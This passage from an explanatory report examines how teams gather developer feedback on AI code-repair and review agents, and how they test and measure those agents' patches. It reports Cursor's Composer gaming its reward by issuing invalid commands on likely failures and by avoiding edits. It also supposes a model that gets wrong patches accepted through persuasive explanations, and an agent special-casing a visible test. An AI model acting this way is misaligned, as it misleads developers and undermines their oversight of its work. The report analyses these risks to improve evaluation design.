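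A team can use code edits to judge whether developers acted on a review comment, without asking them. ByteDance counts how often someone changes the lines that its AI reviewer flagged, though Sun, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in *BitsAI-CR* (2025) that a change may have had another cause. Uber's AI reviewer examines the final code five more times, and a comment counts as addressed if it doesn't reappear in any of those reviews (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, *uReview*, 2025).

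Reverts and incidents are better evidence of harm, but they expose few faults. Microsoft's .NET team merged 535 agent pull requests and reverted 3. If 5% of the merged pull requests (about 27) had been faulty, the reverts would have exposed only one fault in nine.

### What Meta changed after reading engineers' comments

Stated reasons take more effort to collect, but they can show which part of the system to repair. Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 comments from engineers about Meta's Engineering Agent and describe what the company did about them:

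| What the comments were about | Number | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| The test was already fixed or failed only occasionally | 47 | Ran the test again before starting the agent, moved the agent to a more consistent environment, and held back its patch if a person had already proposed one |
| The patch was partly correct and gave the engineer a starting point | 19 | No change reported |
| The agent did not know how the code was used in production | 11 | No change reported |
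| Praise | 8 | None needed |
| Nobody suitable was available to review the patch | 6 | Made titles and descriptions clearer and set up incentives to review |
| The agent should have corrected the test instead of the program | 6 | Added a check for patches that mostly undo the earlier change, and a setting that lets the agent edit tests |
| The agent had missed errors that other checks would find | 3 | Identified further checks to add |

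The new environment was a container, which isolates a program and gives it the same settings on every run. Without one, a test might fail because of something on the machine, and the agent might then change code that already worked. One engineer wrote that a failure was "almost certainly a flaky test", one that passes on some runs and fails on others.

Meta would not have found this problem from a record of acceptances and rejections alone. It might have retrained the model on dozens of rejected patches, some of which were reasonable responses to misleading test results. The comments showed that Meta needed to fix what happened before the agent started. But engineers chose whether to comment, so the 100 comments are not a random sample of opinion. Maddila and colleagues also don't report how much each change raised the acceptance rate.

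### Correcting the current patch

Feedback helps soonest when the tool uses it to improve the patch under review. HULA, the system mentioned earlier in which engineers correct a plan and then the code, belongs to the software company Atlassian. Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024), in *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, describe how it works:

1. An engineer chooses an issue and the code repository it concerns.
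2. A planning agent lists the files to change and describes the change to each. The engineer can edit this plan directly, or add instructions and have the agent write a new one.
3. After the engineer approves the plan, a coding agent writes the code. It revises the code in response to errors from compilers and other checking tools, up to a set number of attempts. The engineer can then give further instructions and have it write the code again.
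4. The engineer submits the result as a pull request, or moves it to a separate branch to finish by hand.

Over two months in 2024, Atlassian's engineers used HULA on 663 issues. HULA produced a plan for 527 of them, and engineers approved 433 of the plans (82%). It then wrote code for 376 issues, but engineers submitted only 95 pull requests and merged 56 (8% of the 663 issues).

Most of the drop-off came after HULA had written the code, so an engineer's approval of a plan poorly predicted whether they would use the code. In a survey of 109 users, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, but only 33% agreed that it solved the issue accurately. Some users wanted to be able to return to the plan after seeing the code, because a mistake in the plan may become obvious only then.

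These figures don't show how much the engineers' corrections helped, because Atlassian had no comparison group working without corrections. The best evidence that HULA needed help comes from a separate test on 369 past Atlassian issues, with no human feedback. The planning agent picked exactly the right files for only 15% of these issues, compared with 84% on SWE-bench Verified. Atlassian's issue descriptions were typically about a quarter as long as the benchmark's, and Atlassian engineers often share the missing details in meetings and chats, which the agent can't access.

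### Changing the written instructions

If a developer has to make the same correction twice, she should write it down for the tool. Many coding agents read a file of project instructions before they start work. After rejecting the guard on the packing list, the shop's developer could add:

```text
Every order for physical goods must have an address.
If one is missing, look for the cause in the checkout code.
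Do not skip the order.
```

Microsoft (2025) recommends a similar practice for developers using .NET MAUI, its toolkit for building apps. A team asks Copilot to study the project and draft the instructions, then removes any that are irrelevant. The instruction file should include a note to add new instructions as the project evolves. Microsoft's main .NET team merged a much larger share of its agent's work after writing instructions for the agent, though the firewall fix and newer models described earlier probably helped too.

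Written instructions take effect on the next task, and anyone can read, correct or delete them. But they can go out of date, so each one needs an owner. If the shop starts selling gift cards by email, for example, a developer might list them as ordinary goods, and the instruction would send the tool looking for a checkout fault that does not exist. Uber's teams keep their own review rules next to the code they apply to, according to AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026), an account of a talk by two Uber engineers. The people who write a rule see how developers reply to its comments and how often they act on them, so they can rewrite it if developers dislike it.

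### Adjusting filters and thresholds

Some feedback shows that the tool should make fewer suggestions. Uber's engineers can rate each AI review comment as useful or not useful and add a note. Choudhary and colleagues use these ratings and other tests to set a separate confidence threshold for each type of reviewer, programming language and kind of comment. They also suppress whole categories that engineers have rated poorly, such as remarks about style and minor changes to logging. A repair tool could do the same with types of patch that developers keep rejecting.

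Accuracy alone is not enough for a review tool. ByteDance's tool once flagged the number 100 in some code because the company's standards discourage unexplained numbers. The comment was correct, but the developer disliked it. Sun and colleagues therefore track two figures for each review rule: the share of its comments that are correct and the share that developers appear to act on. They consider dropping a rule that is usually right if developers ignore it.

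During the first ten weeks of an 18-week record, the comments from ByteDance's tool became more accurate, but developers still changed only about 15% of the flagged lines in Go, one of the company's main languages. The share reached about 20% after the team added more rules, and 26.7% after it began removing the rules whose comments developers acted on least, in week 14. Part of that last increase is automatic, because dropping the rules with the lowest rates raises the average, but developers still benefit from seeing fewer comments they would ignore.

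A filter based only on what developers act on could remove rules that catch serious faults. Developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of ByteDance's comments about spelling, but after 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that can let an attacker read or alter a database. SQL injection accounted for fewer than one comment in a thousand, so its rate is imprecise. Even so, the earlier calculations imply that a team should set a lower threshold for faults that could do serious harm. Meta's RADAR takes harm into account by using past reverts and incidents to decide which runbooks' changes may merge without a person reading them.

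### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how the model behaves on every task, so it needs far more feedback than a new instruction does. Each day, a team at ByteDance labels a sample of the AI reviewer's comments, usually no more than 10%, as correct or incorrect. It then retrains the models on samples from the rules that lead to the most mistakes.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains directly on its users' choices. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

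0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when its chance of acceptance, *p*, is above 0.25, so training teaches the model to show only those suggestions. A team could set any other threshold *t* by using 1 − *t* as the reward for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

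The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The online shop could not copy this because it might collect only a few hundred decisions a month, while Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. The shop's decisions are better used to adjust instructions and thresholds.

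### Learning about hidden patches

A tool that learns from developers' decisions is subject to selection bias, because developers can only judge the patches they see and the tool gets no evidence about the ones its filter hides.

Suppose the shop's tool writes 200 patches a month. Its filter shows developers 100 of them, and they accept 50. Of the 100 hidden patches, 25 are for code that handles dates. An early version of the tool was bad at dates, so the filter gives these patches low scores. The tool has since improved, and 20 of the 25 are now correct. The other 75 hidden patches are all wrong.

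The month's feedback contains 100 decisions, none of them about dates, so retraining the filter on them provides no evidence for raising its scores for date patches. If the team also counts hidden patches as rejected, it adds 20 false rejections to the record every month. The acceptance rate stays at 50%, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

The remedy is to judge a random sample of the hidden patches. If the manager samples ten a month, after three months she will have about seven or eight date patches, about six of them correct. Each sampled patch represents ten hidden ones, so she can estimate that the filter has hidden about 60 correct date patches, or 20 a month.

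Reading the sample takes two and a half hours a month, at 15 minutes per patch. The reader should not see the filter's score, which might influence her judgement. She should also sort the results by type of patch, because some types may be worth showing even though only 20% of the hidden patches are correct overall, well below the 42% threshold for showing one. Date patches, for example, have an 80% chance of being correct. With the earlier illustrative figures, showing a patch with that chance saves 69 minutes on average, so showing all 25 date patches would save about 29 hours a month.

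Meta avoided this problem when it tested its AI judge, because engineers labelled every patch, whatever the judge's verdict. Without those labels, Meta would not have known that the judge would have hidden 11 good patches, about a fifth of all the good ones. Meta's own team also checked a random sample of the agent's patches during the early rollout, so the engineers who used the tool did not have to do all the checking themselves.

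The team can check some patches without anyone reading them. When a developer fixes a fault by hand, the team can run her new tests on the tool's hidden patch for the same fault. Failing these tests would usually rule the patch out, but passing them would show only that it is plausible. To check the tool's abstentions, the team has to make it attempt a few of the faults it would normally decline, because otherwise there is no patch to examine.

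### Rewarding acceptance

A model trained to win acceptance can improve its score by writing better patches or by making bad ones more convincing. Suppose half of a tool's patches are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The team tests two new versions. One writes correct patches 55% of the time. The other is no better at repair, but its explanations are so persuasive that reviewers accept 30% of its wrong patches. For every 100 patches, the averages are:

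| Version | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Better at repair | 49.5 | 4.5 | 54 |
| More persuasive | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Training on acceptance favours the persuasive version, which puts three times as many faults into the code as the original.

A tool rewarded for acceptance can score well by suggesting less code. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, aiming for a high acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found a similar effect when they used predicted acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the top choice for over 60 of 164 problems came from the first fifth of the full text. A fragment is less likely to contain something the programmer dislikes, but it also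 leaves the programmer more code to write.

Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The agent also began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

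None of these cases shows a model learning to write wrong patches that look right. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward exposes a flaw the company can fix. That works when users can see the problem. But in the student experiment described earlier, people often submitted misleading patches even when they had doubts, so a persuasive wrong patch could earn the reward without anyone noticing.

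One proposed remedy is to give more weight to what happens to code after a developer accepts it. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code, and Cursor tracks whether edits persist. These measures are better than acceptance alone because they account for code that a developer accepts and soon deletes. But a fault that nobody notices also stays in the code, and neither company reports whether its new measure reduced the number of faults.

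Penalising reverts would go further. Suppose each accepted patch adds one point, each revert of a faulty patch subtracts *w* points, and developers revert a share *h* of the faulty merges. For every 100 patches, the version that is better at repair scores 54 − 4.5*hw*, and the persuasive version scores 60 − 15*hw*. The version that is better at repair scores higher only if *hw* is greater than about 0.57. A penalty of 1.2 points is enough if developers revert half of the faulty merges, but it has to be about six points if they revert only a tenth.

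A penalty that large depends on very few reverts. At a revert rate of one in ten, the persuasive version would have 1.5 reverts per 100 patches and the better version 0.45, so the team would need several hundred patches from each to tell them apart. No penalty would work for faults that nobody discovers, such as free delivery on an order of 49.50 euros. Training on reverts could favour such faults, because the model is not penalised for them.

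Reverts also arrive too late for rapid retraining. Cursor wants its training data to come from the current version of the model, since older data makes training harder. With a new version every five hours, a revert after 30 days could undo code written by a model 144 versions old.

A better approach is to have a second person carefully check a random sample of accepted patches within a few days. If those checks find half the faults, a small penalty is enough to favour the better version. The team could still use reverts and incidents to decide whether to keep a new version, but not as the main training signal.

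### How much feedback to ask for

Developers have limited patience for helping a repair tool. Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 103 software developers in June 2021 for *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*. Of these, 71 wanted little interaction with the tool beyond giving it the initial information, and only 3 wanted a lot. While 72% would review up to five patches before losing trust or interest, only 22% would review ten.

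However, 58% of respondents in the same survey were willing to tell the tool whether a program's output was right for a given input, though typically for no more than ten questions. The survey predates today's coding agents, and people who now give agents instructions all day may accept more interaction. HULA's users even asked for more chances to give follow-up feedback, but they wanted to use it to correct work they needed, not to answer questions for the tool's benefit.

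More recent experience also suggests that developers volunteer little feedback. Uber's engineers give feedback on only about 10% of its AI reviewer's comments, and ByteDance finds likes and dislikes too sparse to use except as a supplement. A team should therefore collect acceptances, edits and reverts automatically, and ask for a reason, in one short question, only when a developer rejects a patch or rewrites much of it. The team should also schedule time for labelling hidden patches and checking accepted ones, preferably by the people who run the tool.

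This will matter more as agents also take over responding to comments. Will Bond, one of the Uber engineers who gave the talk, pointed out that an agent will deal with 100 trivial comments that would frustrate a person. Uber's measure of how often authors address a comment would then rise even if the comments were useless. Bond warned that the quality of reviews could fall as people become less involved, because their reactions helped Uber improve the system.

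## Who should do the testing and the design?

Once a tool writes the patches, developers spend more of their time deciding what the code should do and checking that it works as intended. A team can also give agents part of that work, but one agent's misunderstanding can then end up in both the patch and the tests, so that a wrong patch passes.

### A test that repeats the agent's mistake

The online shop sells vouchers with a last day of use. A customer complains that the shop refused hers on its last day, 31 March. The check looks like this:

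```python
def voucher_valid(now, last_day):
    return now < last_day
```

The shop stores `last_day` as a date and time. Nobody entered a time, so Python uses midnight at the start of 31 March, and the voucher expires just as its last day begins.

The repair tool treats this as a boundary fault, like the one in the delivery charge, and changes `<` to `<=`. It also writes a test:

```python
last_day = datetime(2026, 3, 31)
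assert voucher_valid(datetime(2026, 3, 31), last_day)
```

This test fails before the patch and passes after it, so the tool appears to have reproduced the fault and fixed it. But the test, like the patch, treats a date without a time as covering the whole day, when it actually means midnight. The test therefore checks the voucher at exactly midnight, the only moment at which the patch makes a difference, and the shop will still refuse a customer who tries to use the voucher at six in the evening.

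Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code affects the tests that AI models write after it. They had five models write solutions to programming exercises and kept the incorrect ones, excluding the faults that were easiest to detect. The models then wrote tests for the same exercises. Tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help.

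Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose hard faults and mostly used small, cheap models. The gap between the rates is more useful, though it may understate the problem for repair tools, which have to read the faulty code before fixing it.

Agents also use test files to see what a program is doing. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at the issues in SWE-bench Verified. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and only five that check one. Unlike a check, a printed value can't make the test fail.

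Writing more tests did not clearly lead to more fixes. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 359 of the 500 issues. When told to write tests, it again solved 359, including 27 it had missed before, but it failed on 27 it had previously solved and produced about 20% more output. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write test files, but these differences could be due to chance. A reviewer can therefore treat an agent's own tests as working notes until someone has checked what they test.

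On at least one measure, the tests that agents add to real projects are not much weaker than people's. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) counted checks that confirm only that something exists, is true or has the right type. These made up 14.6% of agents' checks, a somewhat higher share than for people, but the researchers had expected a larger gap.

Another weakness is that agents rely more on mocks (stand-ins for other parts of a program), according to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026). In a test of the shop's packing list, a mock checkout would probably supply an order with an address, so the test would pass even though the real checkout loses the address.

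### Where independent tests can come from

The most direct remedy is for a person to state the expected behaviour before the tool starts. The shop's manager might write: "A voucher works until the end of its last day." A developer or an agent can turn that into two tests:

```python
assert voucher_valid(datetime(2026, 3, 31, 18, 0), last_day)
assert not voucher_valid(datetime(2026, 4, 1, 0, 0), last_day)
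```

The tool's patch fails the first. A correct patch compares only the dates:

```python
    return now.date() <= last_day.date()
```

The manager has added information that was not in the code or the complaint. Her sentence is still ambiguous because she has not specified which city's time applies, and at 23:30 in Lisbon it is already the next day in Madrid. The case for this remedy rests mostly on logic. In the Google experiment with rubrics, human editing helped an AI judge accept more good patches but did not help it catch bad ones.

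A less demanding option is to have a separate agent write the tests from the complaint without seeing the patch. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support this, because even the same model found more faults when it had not seen the faulty code. But it still missed three-quarters of the faults, and a second agent could make the same assumption about midnight as the first.

Models tend to repeat their own kinds of mistake. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that a model's solutions resembled each other more than people's did, and that people made a wider variety of errors. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), tests built mainly from AI-generated material often missed faults in code written by people. This matters even when a tool writes every patch, because the tests stay in the project and should also catch mistakes that developers make later. Adding more agents may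 not solve this, since they can miss the same faults, as AI reviewers do.

A repair agent that can see the test for six in the evening could write a special case for that time and leave the rest of the day broken. If the team hides the test, the agent has to work from the stated behaviour. However, the test stops being hidden if the agent keeps trying until it passes, because each result reveals something about it. The team can avoid this by saving some tests for a final check. Hidden tests also have to check only the stated behaviour, or they will reject valid patches, as some of the SWE-ABS tests did.

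### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing checks how well tests detect faults. A program makes small changes to the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a planted fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

In the correct voucher patch, a program could replace `<=` with any of Python's five other comparisons. The manager's two tests detect four of these. They miss `==`, which would make the voucher work only on its last day, because neither test uses an earlier date. Adding a test for 30 March detects this replacement too.

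But a perfect mutation score doesn't prove that the code is right. Suppose the tool keeps its wrong patch and writes three tests, which check that the voucher works at midnight on 30 and 31 March and is refused at midnight on 1 April. Those tests detect all five replacements of `<=`, yet the shop still refuses the customer at six in the evening on 31 March. Mutation testing shows whether the tests detect changes to the code's current behaviour, so someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is correct.

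AI models have made the method more practical by writing the missing tests. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports mutation scores of about 89% on two sets of Java programming exercises, higher than those of an established test generator. Results from large commercial programs are more modest.

Meta's system is called ACH, and Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it looks for gaps in tests that protect users' privacy:

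1. Engineers supply a description of a concern, such as a past privacy fault.
2. A model plants a similar fault in a piece of code.
3. ACH discards the fault if the code no longer builds or an existing test detects it.
4. Another model call checks whether the planted fault changes the program's behaviour. Some don't, and no test could detect those.
5. The model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.
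6. An engineer decides whether to keep the test.

In late 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes (units of code). ACH planted 9,095 faults that built successfully and passed the existing tests. The checker judged 4,660 of them to be real changes in behaviour, and ACH produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 ran only lines that the existing tests already ran. A team that judged tests by coverage, the share of code they run, would have discarded them.

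Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but judged only 36% of the tests they rated for privacy relevance to be relevant. They accepted 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues suggest may reflect team culture. ACH's prompt describes the original code as correct, so the tests it generates protect existing behaviour. Given the shop's original code, ACH could produce a test that requires the voucher to fail on 31 March.

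### Tests written for a single change

Meta's newer method writes tests for one proposed change to find out what else it alters. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it overnight on changes that a model had marked as risky. In the more successful of two versions, a model infers the purpose of the change and lists ways it could go wrong. It then plants those faults in the old code and writes tests that detect them. The system runs these tests on the new code. If a test that passed on the old code now fails, the change has altered the code's behaviour, whether intentionally or not.

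This version found differences in 7.9% of the changes it tested, compared with 1.6% for ACH's tests, which the model writes without seeing the change. Most differences were intended or came from faulty tests. AI judges and fixed rules helped sort the differences, and the judges cut the number people had to examine by about 70%.

Meta's team then contacted engineers about 41 differences. It described the change in behaviour and asked whether they had expected it, rather than asking them to read a test. Eight of the 41 were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers took no more than a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours, or about 21 minutes per real fault. That excludes the time Meta's own team spent examining 600 differences by hand. Becker and colleagues also don't know how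 many faults the tests missed.

For a repair tool, this method is better at finding damage than incomplete fixes. It could catch the guard on the packing list by reporting that an order without an address used to stop the program and now disappears from the list. A developer who was asked whether she expected that would probably see the problem. The method could not catch the voucher patch, because the shop refuses the customer at six in the evening both before and after the change.

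### Making design decisions earlier

Stating what a voucher should do is a small piece of design. Companies that use many agents describe a general move toward design work, with engineers writing specifications and deciding a program's structure before any agent writes code. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam describes how this works at Kiro, an Amazon Web Services team that makes software for running coding agents. An engineer there may run as many as 50 agents at once. Kam says that without planning, an agent produces something that suits its own task but causes trouble for everyone else. Her engineers therefore spend much of their time dividing up the work and writing down the team's conventions.

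Kam sorts decisions by how hard they are to undo. Amazon calls easily reversed decisions two-way doors and hard-to-reverse ones one-way doors. Her team adds optional extensions to Kiro freely, but takes more care over how the product remembers information, because customers come to depend on it.

The shop could sort repairs the same way. Changing the comparison in `voucher_valid` is easy to reverse. The tool might instead propose adding 23:59 to the last day of every stored voucher. That would also fix the complaint, but other programs, such as the one that prints vouchers, may read the same data. Someone should approve that plan before the tool writes the patch, because reverting the code would not restore the old data.

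Amazon changed its formal job description for software engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026) published the memo explaining the new role guideline in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The writers considered defining good AI practice but decided that any definition would be out of date within a year. The guideline focuses on results for customers, the business and the team, although the memo also tells engineers to start using AI in their daily work as soon as possible.

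The memo calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but says they correlate well with the results Amazon wants. That doesn't show that using AI more improves results, since stronger teams may also adopt new tools sooner. Kam also warns that people game code and pull request counts, and prefers to track rollbacks and how often engineers have to re-prompt an agent.

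How a company measures AI use can affect whether developers reject patches. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary, points to a tension in the memo it discusses. The memo says engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should report this as "a finding, not a failing", but it also recommends watching the tenth of staff who use AI least. A developer who often overrides a repair tool for good reasons could end up in that group. Recording those reasons would let a manager distinguish careful review from reluctance to use AI.

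These accounts describe how Amazon wants its engineers to work but do not measure whether the software has fewer faults. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one AWS team took an AI model from concept to public release in under a week, which is evidence of speed. At Atlassian, engineers approved most of HULA's plans but merged code for few of the issues, which gives some reason for caution about planning.

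### Dividing the duties in one team

The shop's team could divide the work as follows. No study has tested this arrangement as a whole, and the support for its parts varies.

| Duty | Who does it | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Choose faults for the tool | The team lead, with an automatic filter | Google measured a higher success rate with a filter; the choice of the team lead rests on developers' opinions |
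| State the expected behaviour | The person responsible for that feature | Indirect evidence: researchers could not judge 51 of 77 patches because the intended behaviour was unclear |
| Own the tests | A developer who did not direct the patch; a separate agent may draft them | An experiment supports keeping test writing apart from the code; none of this evidence shows that a human owner adds to the benefit |
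| Review the patch | The owner of the affected code | Mainly argument: she is more likely to know what the code is for |
| Watch the release | The engineer on call and whoever submitted the patch | Practice at Anthropic, without a comparison |
| Maintain the tool | One named developer with time set aside | Meta found and fixed problems by reading engineers' comments, but did not measure the gain from each fix |

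A team of three can't give each duty to a different person, but it should at least make sure that the agent that wrote a patch did not write the only tests for it, and that the person who directed the agent is not the only reviewer. Independent tests require only a second agent that hasn't seen the patch. A second reviewer requires another person's time, so a small team may have to reserve that review for code where a fault would be expensive.

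Developers raised several of these questions before language-model agents existed. For *Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (2022), Winter, Nowack and colleagues held six focus groups with 17 people at Bloomberg, some of whom had built or used a repair tool called Fixie. Some participants suggested sending its patches to the last person who worked on the code, while others suggested the team lead, who could pass each patch to a suitable colleague.

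The choice mattered because patches without a clear owner were easy to neglect. One developer ignored a few patches they did not understand because, they said, "I don't have anyone to ask." A named maintainer for the tool would have given that developer someone to contact. Timing also seemed to matter. Developers accepted 61 of 127 changes (48%) during an event where teams competed to update old code, compared with about 10% in general.

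The participants wanted the tool to start with small fixes and earn their trust. They disagreed about merging patches unread. One would never allow it, while another would consider it after six to eight months in which developers had approved 99% of the fixes without hesitation. They also described work the tool left to them, including repairing tests its changes had broken. Today's agents can do much of that work, so it is more important to decide who checks the tests. Seventeen people at one company can't represent developers in general, but their questions about ownership still apply.

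### What the extra work costs

These duties take time away from reviewing. The shop in the earlier example received 60 patches a week and had five hours to review them. If it takes ten minutes to state a patch's expected behaviour and check its tests, doing this for every patch would take ten hours a week.

Doing it for the ten risky patches would take 100 minutes and leave time to read only 13 patches instead of 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many defects the reviewers catch. Those ten patches contain two defects on average. If the tests expose a quarter of them, as in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, they find half a defect a week. Reviewers who catch 90% of defects would have found nearly all of that anyway, so the tests add almost nothing that week, and the team misses about as many defects by reading fewer routine patches. If reviewers catch only 50%, the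 tests add about a quarter of a defect a week, and the team misses far fewer than that by reading less. Good tests also remain useful after the patch has merged, which this calculation leaves out.

Developers may also know less about their own code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI scored an average of 89% on programming tasks, while 26 who worked without it scored 69%. Right afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line is only a rough sign of understanding, and students doing short exercises differ from developers who maintain a program for years. But a developer who doesn't remember the checkout code will need longer to judge a patch to it.

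### Learning to debug with AI help

The best evidence on skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two small coding tasks with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

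In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, though four people in the other group ran out of time on the second task. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Reviewers also need debugging skill to notice when a patch treats the wrong cause.

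Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. Four who repeatedly asked it to find or check their errors scored lowest, averaging 24%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the differences may reflect the people more than the method.

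Anthropic describes the sample as mostly junior, but more than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher on the quiz at every level of experience. The result therefore applies to anyone learning something new, and juniors are at greater risk mainly because more of their work is new to them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Anthropic expects the effect to be larger with agents that do more of the work than this chat assistant did.

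Other experiments suggest that AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised study of 211 people in which those with access to an AI assistant scored higher on later tests taken without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, 1,222 participants did better while they had AI help and worse once they lost it, especially if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. Not all of this research involves programming, and people again chose how to use the AI.

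A team can act on this without banning the tool. When the voucher complaint arrives, a junior developer could reproduce the fault, write down its cause and draft a test before opening the tool's patch. She would have to ask what time the customer tried to pay, and her test would expose the tool's mistake. This gives her practice in debugging and the team an independent test. Nobody has measured whether this approach preserves skill over months or years. It also delays the fix, so it suits faults that can wait an hour or two.

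## Does software quality hold up?

The evidence is mixed. At one company that roughly doubled its developers' output, the share of changes later undone did not rise. In hundreds of open-source projects that adopted an AI tool, the code became more complex, and a large industry survey links AI use to less stable releases. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

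### Measures of quality

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revert rate | The share of merged changes that someone later undid | It misses faults that nobody notices and faults that developers repair with a further change |
| Change failure rate | The share of releases that fail in use | It depends on how many changes go into each release and on what the company calls a failure |
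| Incidents | Failures that need an urgent response | They are rare, and a company can change its threshold for declaring one |
| Later fixes | The share of merged changes that needed a repair | It rises when people look harder, and it is hard to link a fix to the change that made it necessary |
| Maintainability | Analyser warnings, complexity scores, or the time a later developer needs | Some warnings are harmless, and totals grow with the amount of code |

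A low revert rate may mean that the patches are good or that nobody has noticed the bad ones, such as the shop's `total > 49` patch. The rate of later fixes can rise even as the software improves, because a team that starts checking its merged patches more carefully will find and fix more faults.

The change failure rate depends on how a company groups its changes. Suppose it merges 600 patches over ten weeks and two of them are faulty. If it releases once a week and the faulty patches fall in different weeks, two releases in ten fail, a rate of 20%. If it releases every patch separately, the rate is 0.3%, although the code is the same. A team that releases more often because of AI could therefore improve this figure without improving its software.

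Google's DORA programme, which studies how organisations deliver software, found that the change failure rate did not fit well with its other measures. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA responded in 2024 by adding a rework rate, the share of a team's releases that were unplanned and made only because of a problem in live software.

Incident counts are a more direct measure of harm, but a rise from 10 a year to 15 could easily be due to chance. As with the Claude Code team's reverts, a smaller share of changes can fail while users see just as many failures. The total can even rise while the share falls.

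### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within 12 months. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Conditions were unusually favourable because the company set no limit on the use of AI tools and had many new projects.

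The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To account for changes that affected everyone, they subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Early adopters were already writing far more pull requests than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have made that difference look like an effect of the tools.

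Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while colleagues who have not started go from 20 to 22. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. This estimate is right only if her output would otherwise have grown like theirs. Developers' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports that assumption. But they chose when to start, and some may have done so just as they decided to work harder.

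Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The increase attributed to AI in the within-developer comparison is smaller, a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. Estimates of the average increase over all months after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

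The company's review process changed even more than its output:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
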